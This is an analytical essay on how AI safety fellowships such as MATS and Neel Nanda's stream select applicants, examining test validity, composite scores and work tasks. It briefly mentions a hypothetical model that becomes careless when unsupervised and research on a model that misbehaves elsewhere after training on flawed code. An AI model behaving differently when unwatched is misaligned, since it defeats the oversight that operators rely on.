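The following problem is also invented, and is much shorter than a real test. A company has 400 warehouse robots, all running copies of one AI model. The company updated the model in March. In April, staff noticed that robots on the night shift were leaving one parcel in ten in the wrong bay. The day shift did not have this problem. At night, the lights are dim and there are few supervisors. The company also repainted the robots in March. What might explain the errors, and what should the company check first?

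The night shift is darker as well as less supervised, so the new model might be making errors because it sees badly in dim light. Someone who reads a lot about AI safety may instead decide at once that it gets careless when nobody is watching, because researchers in the field worry about that. The company could leave the lights on for one night without adding supervisors. If the errors stop, poor light was probably the cause.

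A stronger candidate would first check February's records, because the robots may always have been this bad at night, with nobody counting until April. Checking takes an hour, and if the errors predate the update, the company can stop investigating it. Retraining the old model to see which change caused the problem might take three weeks, so it should wait. The new paint is probably irrelevant, and a candidate who spends a paragraph on it has prioritized badly.

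Nobody has published a paper about these robots, so candidates can't answer from memory as they can with a famous post. Experience still helps, since anyone who has debugged a model has probably learned to check old records first.

The fictional setting also leaves out knowledge that helps in real research, such as which questions already have answers and which datasets are unreliable. The programme chooses the problem for candidates, although choosing a problem is part of research taste. The test therefore covers how candidates reason about a given problem, which is narrower than what mentors mean by taste.

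The setting also stops being unfamiliar once candidates discuss it. Hundreds of people take the test in each round, so MATS probably has to keep writing new scenarios, which makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

### The composite score

MATS compared the taste test with the composite score, which it calculated as follows:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

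Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS also lowered the research skills rating of people whose experience was further from the streams they wanted.

Composite scores range from 0 to 4. Suppose an applicant with directly relevant experience gets 3 for research skills, 2 for machine learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 2 for soft skills. Their technical execution score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.7. Their composite score is 0.50 × 3 + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 2, or about 2.75.

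According to MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, staff chose these weights by judgement. Weights fitted to the streams' choices would drop machine learning engineering to zero and more than triple the share for mathematics. They would raise the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, but MATS fitted and tested them on the same 480 people, which overstates the gain. Weighting all five ratings equally worked as well as the official formula. The taste test was therefore compared with a fairly rough score.

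### How well the test predicted mentors' choices

Among the 393 people with complete results, the taste test had an AUC of 0.634 for predicting whether any stream ranked them (95% interval 0.570 to 0.694). The composite had an AUC of 0.624 for the same people.

| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Share a stream considered further | Share a stream ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 76% | 47% |
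| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 62% | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 55% | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 42% | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 42% | 12% |

People with the top grade were about four times as likely to get onto a stream's list as people with the bottom grade. Chance would not easily explain the jump from "Meets" to "Exceeds", but it could explain the gaps between the lower grades. Streams considered more of the top group further than of the bottom group, and then ranked 62% of the top-grade people they had considered, compared with 29% of the bottom-grade people.

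Still, the test would make a poor filter on its own. Of the 55 people with the top grade, 29 didn't make any list, and 74 of the 100 unflagged people who did make one had a lower grade. Scores for ranked and unranked applicants overlap a lot, with averages of 54.2 and 50.4, according to MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*.

The taste test and the composite predicted the streams' choices about equally well, but the correlation between the two scores was only 0.03. If both had measured the same quality, the correlation would have been much higher.

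Two unrelated scores should predict better together than either does alone. Under the usual assumption that scores follow a bell curve, two scores this strong should reach a combined AUC of about 0.68. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports 0.669 for the composite plus the final taste score, and 0.676 for the composite plus Part 1 alone. Adding Part 1 raised the AUC by 0.051, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.104, which just includes zero, while adding a coding test raised it by only 0.011. The Part 1 gain was the largest of eight that MATS calculated, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

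MATS concludes from these figures that no extra signal substantially improves on the composite, which seems too pessimistic about the taste test. A gain of 0.05 is large when the composite alone scores 0.62 and a coin toss would score 0.50, and it's close to what we'd expect from the near-zero correlation. There is too little data to be confident, but it favours keeping the test.

### Whether the test needs two parts

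Scores on the two parts correlated at 0.64. Part 1 (AUC 0.634) predicted the streams' choices as well as the final score did, and Part 2 (AUC 0.607) predicted them slightly less well. MATS's *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses* calls the parts "substantially redundant" and suggests a one-part test for autumn to save applicants time.

Overlapping parts can still be useful, because any short test contains a lot of luck and a second part that measures the same ability averages some of it out. If the parts are equally good measures of one ability, a standard formula predicts that two different versions of a one-part test would correlate at 0.64, and two versions of the full test at 2 × 0.64 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.78. Dropping a part would therefore make individual scores noticeably less reliable, even if the difference is too small to see in 393 people's AUC.

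The markers may also not have judged each part separately. A marker who was impressed by Part 1 may have been generous with Part 2, which would raise the correlation without making the test any better. MATS doesn't report who marked the answers or how often two markers would agree on a grade.

Experienced researchers often disagree on this kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of how well AI models judge safety research. To build it, Baig and colleagues had experienced safety researchers score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They then kept only the comparisons about which researchers felt strongly confident, but still estimate that a researcher would agree with the resulting preferences only 77% of the time. A rubric for a fictional problem may produce more agreement, because its writer knows which details matter,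 but MATS should measure that agreement before it rejects anyone for a low grade.

### High scores from people who misused AI

MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools on the test. Their average score was 64.2, nearly the same as the top grade's 64.4. A language model can reason about a problem it hasn't read about, so a fictional setting doesn't prevent this kind of cheating.

Streams ranked three of the 24 flagged applicants. They would have ranked about 11 if they had treated them like others with similar scores. MATS interprets this as streams discounting the scores when they had evidence of misuse. That is probably right, though the flagged applicants may also have had weaker applications in other ways. The flag evidently didn't lead to automatic rejection. Some of the 55 people with the top grade may have used AI without anyone noticing.

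These high scores are somewhat surprising, given that Claude Fable 5, which came out after the summer round, agreed with the researchers' preferences on only 60% of the pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues used. Choosing between two plausible proposals may be harder than answering a set problem. The marking scheme could also have rewarded things that models do easily, such as listing many hypotheses and a sensible check for each. MATS could find out by having models take the test openly and comparing their answers with those of good researchers.

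The flagged answers also make the test look slightly less predictive, because they received high scores but few rankings. Using the grades alone, the AUC is 0.60 if we count the flagged people as having the top grade and 0.63 if we leave them out. Leaving them out would probably raise the AUC for the full scores by a similar amount, to about 0.66.

### Who took the test, and whether mentors saw the scores

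People who took the test had stronger applications than those who didn't. Their composites averaged 2.68, compared with 2.25 for the others in the last stage, and streams ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the others. MATS therefore concludes that the test's AUC is too high.

This doesn't follow, because the AUC only compares test-takers with each other. Range restriction did weaken the composite, whose AUC was 0.68 among everyone in the last stage and 0.62 among test-takers. But the same restriction should have had little effect on the taste test's AUC, since taste scores were almost unrelated to composites. Everyone in the last stage had also already been selected mainly on the composite, and nobody on a taste score. So the near tie between the two scores probably overstates how well the taste test compares with the composite, though for a different reason from the one MATS gives.

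Opting in could have inflated the test's own AUC in another way. Streams that asked for the test presumably used the results. If a mentor prefers people because they have high scores, the scores will predict the mentor's choices even if they measure nothing useful. The low ranking rate for flagged people suggests that mentors saw at least some of the results. An AUC of 0.63 is too low for mentors to have followed the scores closely, but even a little reliance on them could produce a figure like that.

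MATS could check this with data it already has. Many applicants applied to several streams, so some must have taken the test for one stream and also applied to another that didn't require it. If their scores predict the choices of mentors who never saw the scores, the test measures something that mentors value independently of the scores. In a future round, MATS could hide the scores of a random half of applicants until mentors have made their lists.

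The outcome is also crude, since it treats a place on any stream's list as success. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* emphasises how differently streams choose, reporting correlations between the composite and a stream's own order of preference that range from −0.60 to 0.88 across 25 streams. Most streams ranked fewer than ten people, and chance alone would produce almost exactly this much spread. The correlations therefore don't show that streams differ this much, though they may well. On average, the composite was only weakly related to the order in which mentors ranked people they already wanted.

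### Applicants with weaker records

A test unrelated to the composite could help people with little on their CVs, but in summer 2026 the composite ruled out most of them before anyone took the test.

There is some evidence that mentors do want such people. MATS's *D1 — Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counted how many of five scores, including the composite, the taste test and a coding test, were above the median for each applicant. Streams ranked 9% of applicants with no scores above the median and 67% of the 24 applicants with all five above it.

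Applicants with mixed scores are more relevant here. Streams ranked 18.2% of the 170 applicants who had a below-average composite but at least two other good scores, and 16.5% of the 188 who had an above-average composite but at most one other good score. MATS describes the first rate as a "small chance" and says that people with a high composite alone were still likely to get ranked, but the two rates in its table are nearly the same.

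This comparison is flawed, however, because MATS treated a missing score as a low one, so anyone who didn't take the taste test couldn't earn all five points. Test-takers did better with streams anyway, and they must make up a large share of the people with several good scores. A fairer comparison would include only people who took every test.

### The policy writing test

MATS used a different test for applicants who wanted to work on policy and governance. It asked them for a piece of writing, and 82 people completed it. According to the analysis, scores were "visibly higher" for ranked applicants, but the table on the same page shows a mean of 3.2 and a median of 3.5 for both the 16 ranked and the 66 unranked applicants.

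MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* gives the policy/governance test an AUC of 0.533, with an interval from 0.378 to 0.685. With only 16 ranked people, the data are consistent with the test being useless or being as good as the taste test. MATS's notes mention a generated explanation for each grade, so a language model probably did the grading.

Ratings of applicants' research skills predicted the streams' choices much better, with an AUC of 0.79 among 423 people. That figure is inflated because a low rating kept people from reaching the streams. Streams ranked none of the 91 people rated 2 or below for research skills. Many of them probably never had the chance to take the writing test, so we can't tell whether good writing would have changed any mentor's mind.

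### From selection to research performance

A programme ultimately wants to know whether people who do well on the test go on to do good research. Mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows when the analysis appeared, and MATS doesn't seem to have published a comparison of test scores with mentor ratings since. The best evidence so far comes from earlier cohorts, which applied without this test.

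MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used application data from three cohorts to account for mentors' later ratings of fellows. The data included a coding test score, education, and counts of the skills each applicant was familiar with, had applied or was expert in. For the last two cohorts, the data also included a central review's ratings of research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. R-squared is the share of the variation in mentors' ratings that the data account for.

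| Cohort | Fellows | R-squared | R-squared to expect from useless data | R-squared after correcting for this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 | about 0 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The last two columns are rough calculations that assume five measures for cohort 7.0 and nine for the others. They matter because a formula with nine adjustable weights will fit the ratings of only 55 fellows partly by chance. MATS's commentary says application data explain less than 25% of the variation. This contradicts two of its three figures, but it is about right after the correction.

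An application partly predicts how mentors will rate a fellow, but most of the variation in ratings remains unexplained. Some of that variation is due to the mentor, the project and luck, which no application could measure.

Human reviewers seem to have contributed most of the useful information. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four central review ratings that people assigned gave an R-squared of 0.16 for one cohort and 0.18 for the next. A language model's counts of applicants' skills gave 0.05 and 0.06, about what three random numbers would give. MATS points out that this comparison is unfair to its summer 2026 process, where a model did a much more detailed review, but nobody has tested that review against mentors' ratings.

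Scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, predicted admission to those cohorts but not mentors' ratings, and the taste test could have the same problem. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* also shows that in all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to be rated lower for alignment with the programme's mission.

This doesn't necessarily mean that coding ability is useless or that good coders care less about safety. Suppose applicants are strong or weak at coding and strongly or weakly motivated, with all four combinations equally common. Each strength adds one point to a fellow's performance, and the programme accepts everyone with at least one strength. Among applicants, strong coders would perform one point better on average than weak coders. Among fellows, the advantage is only half a point, because every weak coder who got in is strongly motivated.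 For the same reason, coding ability and motivation appear to conflict among fellows, although they were unrelated among applicants.

Something similar may explain why scores on Anthropic and OpenAI's five-hour engineering task were almost unrelated to the composite. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* also shows that people with higher mathematics ratings tended to do worse on the task. Perhaps good mathematicians could reach the task stage with weaker engineering skills. The stream rejected 80 people after the task, but mentors in other streams still ranked about 23 of them.

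Comparing average ratings before and after a change in selection won't settle the matter either. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even when MATS introduced a partial central review. Mentors may rate fellows relative to others they have recently supervised, which would keep the average the same however much fellows improved.

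A better check is whether fellows with higher taste scores get higher ratings than others in their cohort. Test-takers made up 103 of the 189 people whom streams ranked in summer 2026, so perhaps 70 of the 126 people with offers had taken the test. If the correlation in that group were 0.2, the true value could be from about −0.04 to 0.42. MATS would need nearly 200 fellows who had taken the test to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. That would take about three cohorts at the 2026 rate, or fewer now that everyone on the empirical track can take the test.

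## Neel Nanda's application task: doing the research instead of proposing it

Applicants to Neel Nanda's MATS stream have to do a small research project. In the August 2025 round, they chose a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. They worked on it for about 12 hours, or 20 at most, and sent Nanda a write-up of what they had learned. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary. Time spent learning about the field beforehand didn't count toward the limit, and applicants could use AI tools. They could also submit interpretability work they had already done, but Nanda held it to a higher standard.

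Nanda chooses applicants mainly by their work on the task. The 2024 applicant who had 12 interviews with other mentors quotes him in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* as saying that his process is "heavily based on a work task" and has no interviews. Applicants therefore won't get follow-up questions, so the write-up has to answer the obvious ones in advance.

In *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, Ha (2025) announced the same two phases with the same number of places for the next round. Ha didn't mention how long the task should take, so the time limits may have changed. The latest round closed on 11 September 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Neel Nanda Stream, MATS Program (Winter 2026)*.

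The clearest change is in what Nanda wants people to study. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which came out while summer 2026 applications were open, his team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models and now preferred problems that bear directly on whether very advanced AI turns out well. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page for winter 2027 lists some suitable methods that don't look inside the model at all, such as editing its written reasoning to see what it does next. This probably helps newcomers, who can run such experiments with little more than Python.

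### What Nanda looks for

Nanda's ideal application "teaches me something new". The applicant forms a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. In August 2025, he said he looks for clear writing, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism, pragmatism and good taste, by which he meant choosing interesting problems and making good decisions.

Nanda gave fuller advice for an earlier round on MATS's *AI Interpretability* page. Applicants can show truth-seeking by explaining what they believe and why, and scepticism by discussing the limits of their evidence and what else could explain it. He prefers a small claim with solid support to a fascinating one that goes far beyond the data. He also hopes to see an experiment he hadn't thought of. Enthusiasm matters for the work, but he gives it little weight because it is easy to fake.

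Applicants could explain what they expected before each experiment, but Nanda was also happy for them to try many things and interpret the results afterwards. Anyone who does that needs to be especially sceptical, since one of 50 graphs will probably look interesting by chance.

Nanda would take someone who was acceptable at all the core skills or outstanding at one. MATS's composite score is less favorable to the second kind of person, because one excellent rating and several poor ones add up to a mediocre total.

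The faults he warns about mostly come from inexperience. People new to the field often read and think for too long before they run anything. Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, adds that they repeat published work, or choose topics that were popular a year or two earlier without realising that the field has moved on. They also rely on weak evidence for a positive result because they think only positive results are worth reporting. He would much rather read a careful analysis of an experiment that didn't work. He recommends that papers make one to three main claims, because readers won't remember more than a few sentences. The same advice should suit a 12-hour project.

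### What a project reveals that a proposal can't

In early 2025, Nanda suggested that applicants study how models solve hard maths problems by reasoning at length. A model might make steady progress, or each line might be another chance to find the key idea by luck.

Suppose an applicant investigates this question (the application and its numbers are invented). The applicant finds four problems that a small model solved, cuts off the model's written reasoning at four points, and has the model finish it 20 times from each point. The table shows how often the model reaches the right answer.

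| Problem | Cut at 20% | Cut at 40% | Cut at 60% | Cut at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| D | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 45% | 60% | 75% | 90% |

On problems B, C and D, the success rate jumps from 30% to 90% between two cuts, and on A it had presumably jumped before the first. The average rises by 15 points at each cut only because the jumps come at different points, but a careless applicant would wrongly report that the model makes steady progress.

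A gradual rise over 20% of the text would also look like a jump in this table, so a sceptical applicant would make finer cuts around each jump. They would then check whether the key idea appears where the success rate changes. They would also say in the summary that they had tested one small model on four problems and picked only successful attempts.

Both applicants could have written the same excellent proposal, with the same cuts and the same graph of the average. A mentor could not have told from it which applicant would look at the individual problems, because that difference only appears once they have results they could misread.

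A project also shows what people do when an experiment fails. Suppose the applicant's first problems were too easy, and the model got 95% right wherever the reasoning was cut. In a proposal, they could cover this with a one-sentence fallback plan, but in the project they have lost two of their 12 hours and must decide whether to look for harder problems or drop the question. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda advises changing approach after two hours of learning nothing, and he considers it fine to choose another problem after two or three dead ends.

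The task is a weaker test of honesty than it might seem, because Nanda sees only what applicants report. Someone who ran ten experiments and left out the eight that failed could look better than someone who described all ten. Asking for a short log of everything the applicant tried would help, though people could leave things out of that too. Nanda also can't check how many hours they worked.

Proposals may be a better test of how well someone chooses a problem. A 12-hour limit rules out most good research questions, while a proposal can show how someone would use three months. When Lee Sharkey was at Apollo Research, he asked applicants to his interpretability stream for a project proposal and gave them a list of example ideas. MATS quotes him predicting that applicants who invented their own idea would, on average, have the same chances as those who didn't. He was most excited by people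 who could generate good directions, but expected most applicants to be worse than he was at finding directions that interested him.

Nanda also gives applicants a long list of suggested problems. Applicants who pick one show less of their ability to choose a problem, although they still have to narrow it down and decide what to try first. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for making the task accessible to newcomers. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about research taste at first, because it is slow to learn. He suggests they borrow a problem from a mentor or extend a paper.

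The list also shows applicants what the grader likes. Nanda says he is open to anything that shows strong research skill, but is more excited by work that matches his interests. In the earlier round, he named "shared research taste" as a criterion and advised applicants not to optimise for it. That advice is hard to follow when there are about 32 places and ignoring the list is risky.

Keeping the list private would probably be worse, because Nanda's interests have changed quickly. Until early 2025, he mainly wanted projects on one technique, sparse autoencoders. He then told applicants he had become less excited about it, and by September he was calling small refinements of it a fad. Without a public list, people who know his team would still have heard about this, but an outsider who had carefully read the previous year's papers could easily have spent 12 hours on the wrong topic.

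### From 32 people to eight

Nanda uses more than the write-ups to choose his fellows. About 32 applicants enter a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For the first three weeks, they work part-time, learning and doing projects of a few days each with other participants. For the last two, they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. About eight people, chosen largely on how their sprint went, then go on to 12 weeks in person, where they write a paper in pairs and meet Nanda for an hour and a half each week.

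A sprint gives much better evidence than the first task because it involves two full-time weeks, or roughly 80 hours, of work. For example, suppose 40 applicants would make excellent researchers, but the write-ups are so noisy that only 16 of them are among the 32 accepted. Without the sprint, if the write-ups couldn't separate those 32 any further, Nanda would have to choose eight at random and would get four excellent researchers on average.

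Now suppose that three-quarters of the excellent people do well in the sprint, along with a quarter of the others. That makes 12 excellent people and four others. If Nanda chooses eight of these 16, he gets six excellent researchers on average instead of four.

But the sprint doesn't help the 24 excellent applicants Nanda turned down at the start. Later evidence can correct a mistaken acceptance, but a mistaken rejection stands unless the person applies again, which he encourages. This is a good reason to accept four times as many people as he can eventually supervise, so that somebody whose write-up came 25th still has a chance.

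Working in pairs makes it harder to judge each candidate. One person may have done most of the work on a good sprint project, and a strong researcher can get stuck with a partner who contributes little. But the fellows will also write their papers in pairs, so Nanda also needs to know how well they work with someone else.

Some sprint projects continue after the phase ends. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (Caples, Nainani and colleagues, 2025) is an interim report on work that began in one of Nanda's sprints. The team looked for circuits, the parts of a model that together produce a particular behaviour, in a Google model with about nine billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler features, and binary masking, which either keeps a feature or removes it completely. They also shared a notebook so that readers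 could try the method. The work was still unfinished, which suggests that what Nanda judges after two weeks is often a promising start.

People he doesn't choose can also benefit from the sprint. In one cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors through the exploration phase, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their projects. Arthur Conmy, who works with Nanda at Google DeepMind, plans to interview sprint participants Nanda doesn't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page. Conmy cares a lot about how fast people carry out projects, which is hard to judge from a written application.

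### Potential and credentials

Nanda says he sets such a long task mainly to be fair. He wants to judge people's potential, "not just what you've already done", though he admits the process is still "super noisy". Five of his eight scholars in one 2025 cohort had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. Halfway through the programme, some of them had helped explain why training a model to write flawed code makes it misbehave elsewhere.

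People without interpretability experience can still have impressive credentials. Nanda has listed the backgrounds of 33 scholars from four cohorts, and at least 12 had a PhD or were working on one. The group also included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two financial traders. Almost all scholars in recent cohorts have published a conference paper as joint first author. That reflects well on the programme, but we can't tell how much of the success came from choosing the right people and how much from Nanda's supervision.

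In summer 2026, 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through the regular MATS process, which allows a more direct comparison. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that nine of them passed the second stage, and streams ranked five of those nine (56%). The other 14 failed it, mostly by a clear margin, but streams still ranked eight of them (57%). Streams ranked only 11% of the other low scorers whom MATS let through.

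So the central process would have rejected eight people whom a mentor wanted. However, MATS notes that most of these rankings came through Nanda's separate process, so they mainly show that he disagreed with the composite score. He had seen five weeks of these people's work by then, so his judgement was better informed. Outside reviewers could settle which assessment was better by comparing the research that both groups later produced.

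### Unpaid hours

Every 100 applicants Nanda turns down have together put in about 1,200 unpaid hours. He says he designed the task to be worth doing whatever the outcome. He considers it a realistic simulation of research, and some unsuccessful applicants have told him they enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue a research career.

The reply is partly convincing, although people who hated the task are less likely to write to Nanda. He advises anyone entering the field to spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and the task could be one of them. It also leaves applicants with research that they can publish or show to another mentor. The autumn 2026 fellow spent at least as long answering ordinary stream questions, and those answers are much less useful elsewhere.

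The reply works less well for people with full-time jobs or children. Twelve hours is most of a weekend, and the unlimited preparation time favours people who can spend months learning beforehand. Nanda tries to allow for differences in prior knowledge, but he can only guess at them. Those who get in then need two free weeks for the sprint, and most events take place between 5 and 8 p.m. in Britain, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia.

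A programme that copied the task could set a two-hour version first and pay the best applicants to do the full one. That would waste less of applicants' time, but the programme would have to reject most of them on much weaker evidence and would probably lose some of the people the long task is meant to find.

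## How answers are rewarded for matching the field's own priorities

Nanda gives little weight to enthusiasm because applicants can easily fake it, but other programmes try to find out whether applicants worry about the same dangers as people already in the field. ERA wanted research questions relevant to extreme risk, and in summer 2026 MATS scored each applicant on how closely their priorities matched a set ranking.

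### MATS's ranking of AI risks

On the first form, applicants ranked a set of AI risks. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS scored each list from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference order. MATS calls this a theory-of-change score, although a ranked list of risks doesn't explain how anyone would reduce them. The list of fields in MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* shows that applicants also explained their top three choices in writing.

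MATS doesn't seem to have published the question's wording, the list of risks, the scoring formula or the reference order, or to have said who set that order. This makes the score hard to interpret, because the right order depends on whether the question asked candidates to rank risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they are, or how much one more researcher could help.

Experts also rank risks differently depending on the question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks. The experts expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They also estimated each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to prevent one. According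 to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that chance stayed above 10% for five risks. These included environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment", but not competitive dynamics or false information. An applicant who ranked unemployment above false information would therefore agree with the experts on the second question but not the first.

The table shows how applicants with different scores did. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

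| Applicants by ranking score | Average score | Share a stream considered | Share who got onto a stream's list | Share of those considered who got onto a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

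The AUC for getting onto a list was 0.646 among all 2,199 applicants with a score (95% interval 0.607 to 0.688). Among the 791 people in the last stage of the empirical track, it was 0.612 (0.562 to 0.661). MATS concludes that most of the effect came before the last stage, when people with low scores dropped out.

MATS's own figures don't support this. The two AUCs are close, and their intervals overlap a lot. In the table, streams were about twice as likely to consider an applicant from the highest fifth as one from the lowest. Among the applicants they considered, they were again about twice as likely to list one from the highest fifth. So roughly half of the fourfold gap comes from mentors' decisions about applicants they were already considering.

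It's unclear what the mentors were responding to. They may have seen the score or read the written reasons. People with conventional priorities may also have done more relevant research, in which case the score could predict mentors' choices even if no mentor cared about the order.

MATS recommends keeping the question as a cheap and effective screen, but cautions against trusting the score blindly. Rejecting the lowest-scoring fifth would have removed 449 people, including about 17 whom streams wanted. Those 17 were 9% of everyone who got onto a list. This may be an acceptable loss for a question that costs almost nothing to mark, but nobody has yet checked whether fellows with high scores do better research. The description of the winter 2027 application on MATS's website doesn't mention a ranking.

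MATS also counted how many kinds of AI safety activity each applicant ticked on the form, such as a course or a research programme. This count predicted almost nothing, with an AUC of 0.525. But someone who had spent a year in a research programme got the same count as someone who had taken one short course, so the result is weak evidence about whether experience matters. Length of involvement had an AUC of 0.597 among the 1,235 applicants who gave a usable answer. MATS describes that as close to chance too, but it isn't far below the AUC for the ranking.

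References from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other type of reference, and MATS suggests pointing them out to mentors. An outsider might learn how the field usually ranks risks in an afternoon, but can't get one of these references without already knowing people in the field.

### The discount for distant experience

MATS's composite score also favoured people already close to the field. MATS multiplied each applicant's research skills rating by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant.

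Suppose a physicist with an outstanding record gets 4 out of 4 for research skills, and MATS classes the experience as distant. The rating becomes 4 × 0.60 = 2.4. Research skills make up half of the composite, so losing 1.6 points lowers the composite by 0.8. If MATS had classed the experience as adjacent, the rating would have been 3.4 and the composite would have dropped by only 0.3.

A loss of 0.8 is hard to make up. Technical execution has a weight of 0.35, so the physicist would need about 2.3 more points there, on a scale that stops at 4. The best researchers also lose the most from the discount. A distant applicant with a rating of 1 loses only 0.2, while the physicist's 4 counts for less than a 3 from someone with direct experience.

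Some discount is reasonable, since someone who has studied language models for three years will probably make faster progress in a 12-week project. But the multiplier depends on what people have worked on, while the ranking measures what they think is important, so the physicist could match the reference order perfectly and still lose points to the 0.8 multiplier.

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tested other values for the multiplier, from 0.7 to 1.0 for adjacent experience and from 0.4 to 0.7 for distant experience. None raised the AUC by more than 0.01, so MATS called the current values "essentially optimal". But the test included no value above 0.7 for distant experience, so it can't show whether a large penalty is necessary. The data came from 480 people in the last stage, and the discount had probably already kept many distant applicants out of it. The multiplier could also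 matter to individual applicants even if it barely changes the AUC, because 0.8 points could easily decide whether someone reaches the mentors.

Policy and governance applicants received two relevance ratings, one for policy and one for technical work. According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, few were rated distant on both. Separate ratings seem better for people who change fields, since a civil servant who has never trained a model can still have directly relevant experience.

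### What got people interviews at the Lateral Workshop

The Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety, received more than 700 applications for its first cohort. In a 2026 post about what distinguished the applications, Jacob wrote on the team's behalf that Lateral had decided to interview nearly everyone who stated the field's priorities clearly. Most unsuccessful applicants had not absorbed those priorities.

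Lateral accepted that many other risks are real but thought that people in neighbouring fields were better placed to work on them. Jacob advised applicants to look at neglected risks and to consider the scale of each risk. In practice, neglected risks are often future ones, since companies and governments already put more effort into current problems. Applicants with less experience could make up for it by thinking carefully.

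Reviewers preferred answers that explained how a danger would come about over answers that only named it. Instead of writing "AI could undermine our institutions," an applicant could write that a government might let AI systems run its benefits office, lose the staff who know how to do the work, and then be unable to switch the systems off when they start making harmful decisions. A reader can question each step, whether or not they think this risk is the most important.

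However, Lateral also disliked answers that seemed to guess what the reviewers wanted. To learn the field's priorities, Jacob advises starting with LessWrong, the 80,000 Hours podcast, or scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI might develop. Someone who does this for a month before applying will naturally repeat some of the phrases, and a reviewer may be unable to distinguish them from someone who copied the phrases without understanding them.

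Jacob doesn't describe any check on whether the reviewers could tell these people apart, and says they surely misread a handful of the applicants they rejected. Suppose 100 applicants state the priorities clearly, but 30 of them are only guessing at what Lateral wants. A reviewer who spots 60% of the guessers and wrongly suspects 20% of the others will reject 18 guessers and 14 sincere applicants, and 12 of the remaining 68 will still be guessers. These numbers are invented, but a reviewer would have to be very good at this to avoid rejecting many sincere applicants.

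An interviewer has a better chance of telling whether an applicant understands a ranking or has memorised it, because they can ask how it would change if the facts were different. Suppose an applicant worries most about engineered pandemics because almost anyone can order the DNA to make a virus. The interviewer could ask how they would rank the risks if every company that sells DNA screened its orders. An applicant who understands the reason might say that the risk would fall, but would ask about machines that make DNA in the buyer's own lab. One who memorised the ranking will probably just repeat that pandemics are dangerous. Lateral's decision to interview nearly everyone who gave a clear answer therefore makes sense, as long as the interviews included questions like this.

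Past work can also show understanding. A reviewer of about 1,000 applications to a technical course at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety online, looked for people who named specific risks and had done more than watch videos and read LessWrong. Good evidence included writing an explanation of a technical concept or leading a discussion about one. An explanation is harder to fake than an opinion, because someone who doesn't understand the concept will usually make mistakes. But writing an explanation takes free time, as does organising a Saturday reading group, which Lateral counted as a sign of commitment.

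### Whether shared priorities should count

The most obvious argument for selecting on priorities is that these programmes exist for a specific purpose. MATS tells applicants that philanthropists fund it and that its only goal is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It wants people who are committed to that goal, and "not just a general career in AI". A fellow can also use safety research skills to make AI systems more powerful, and AI companies pay very well for those skills.

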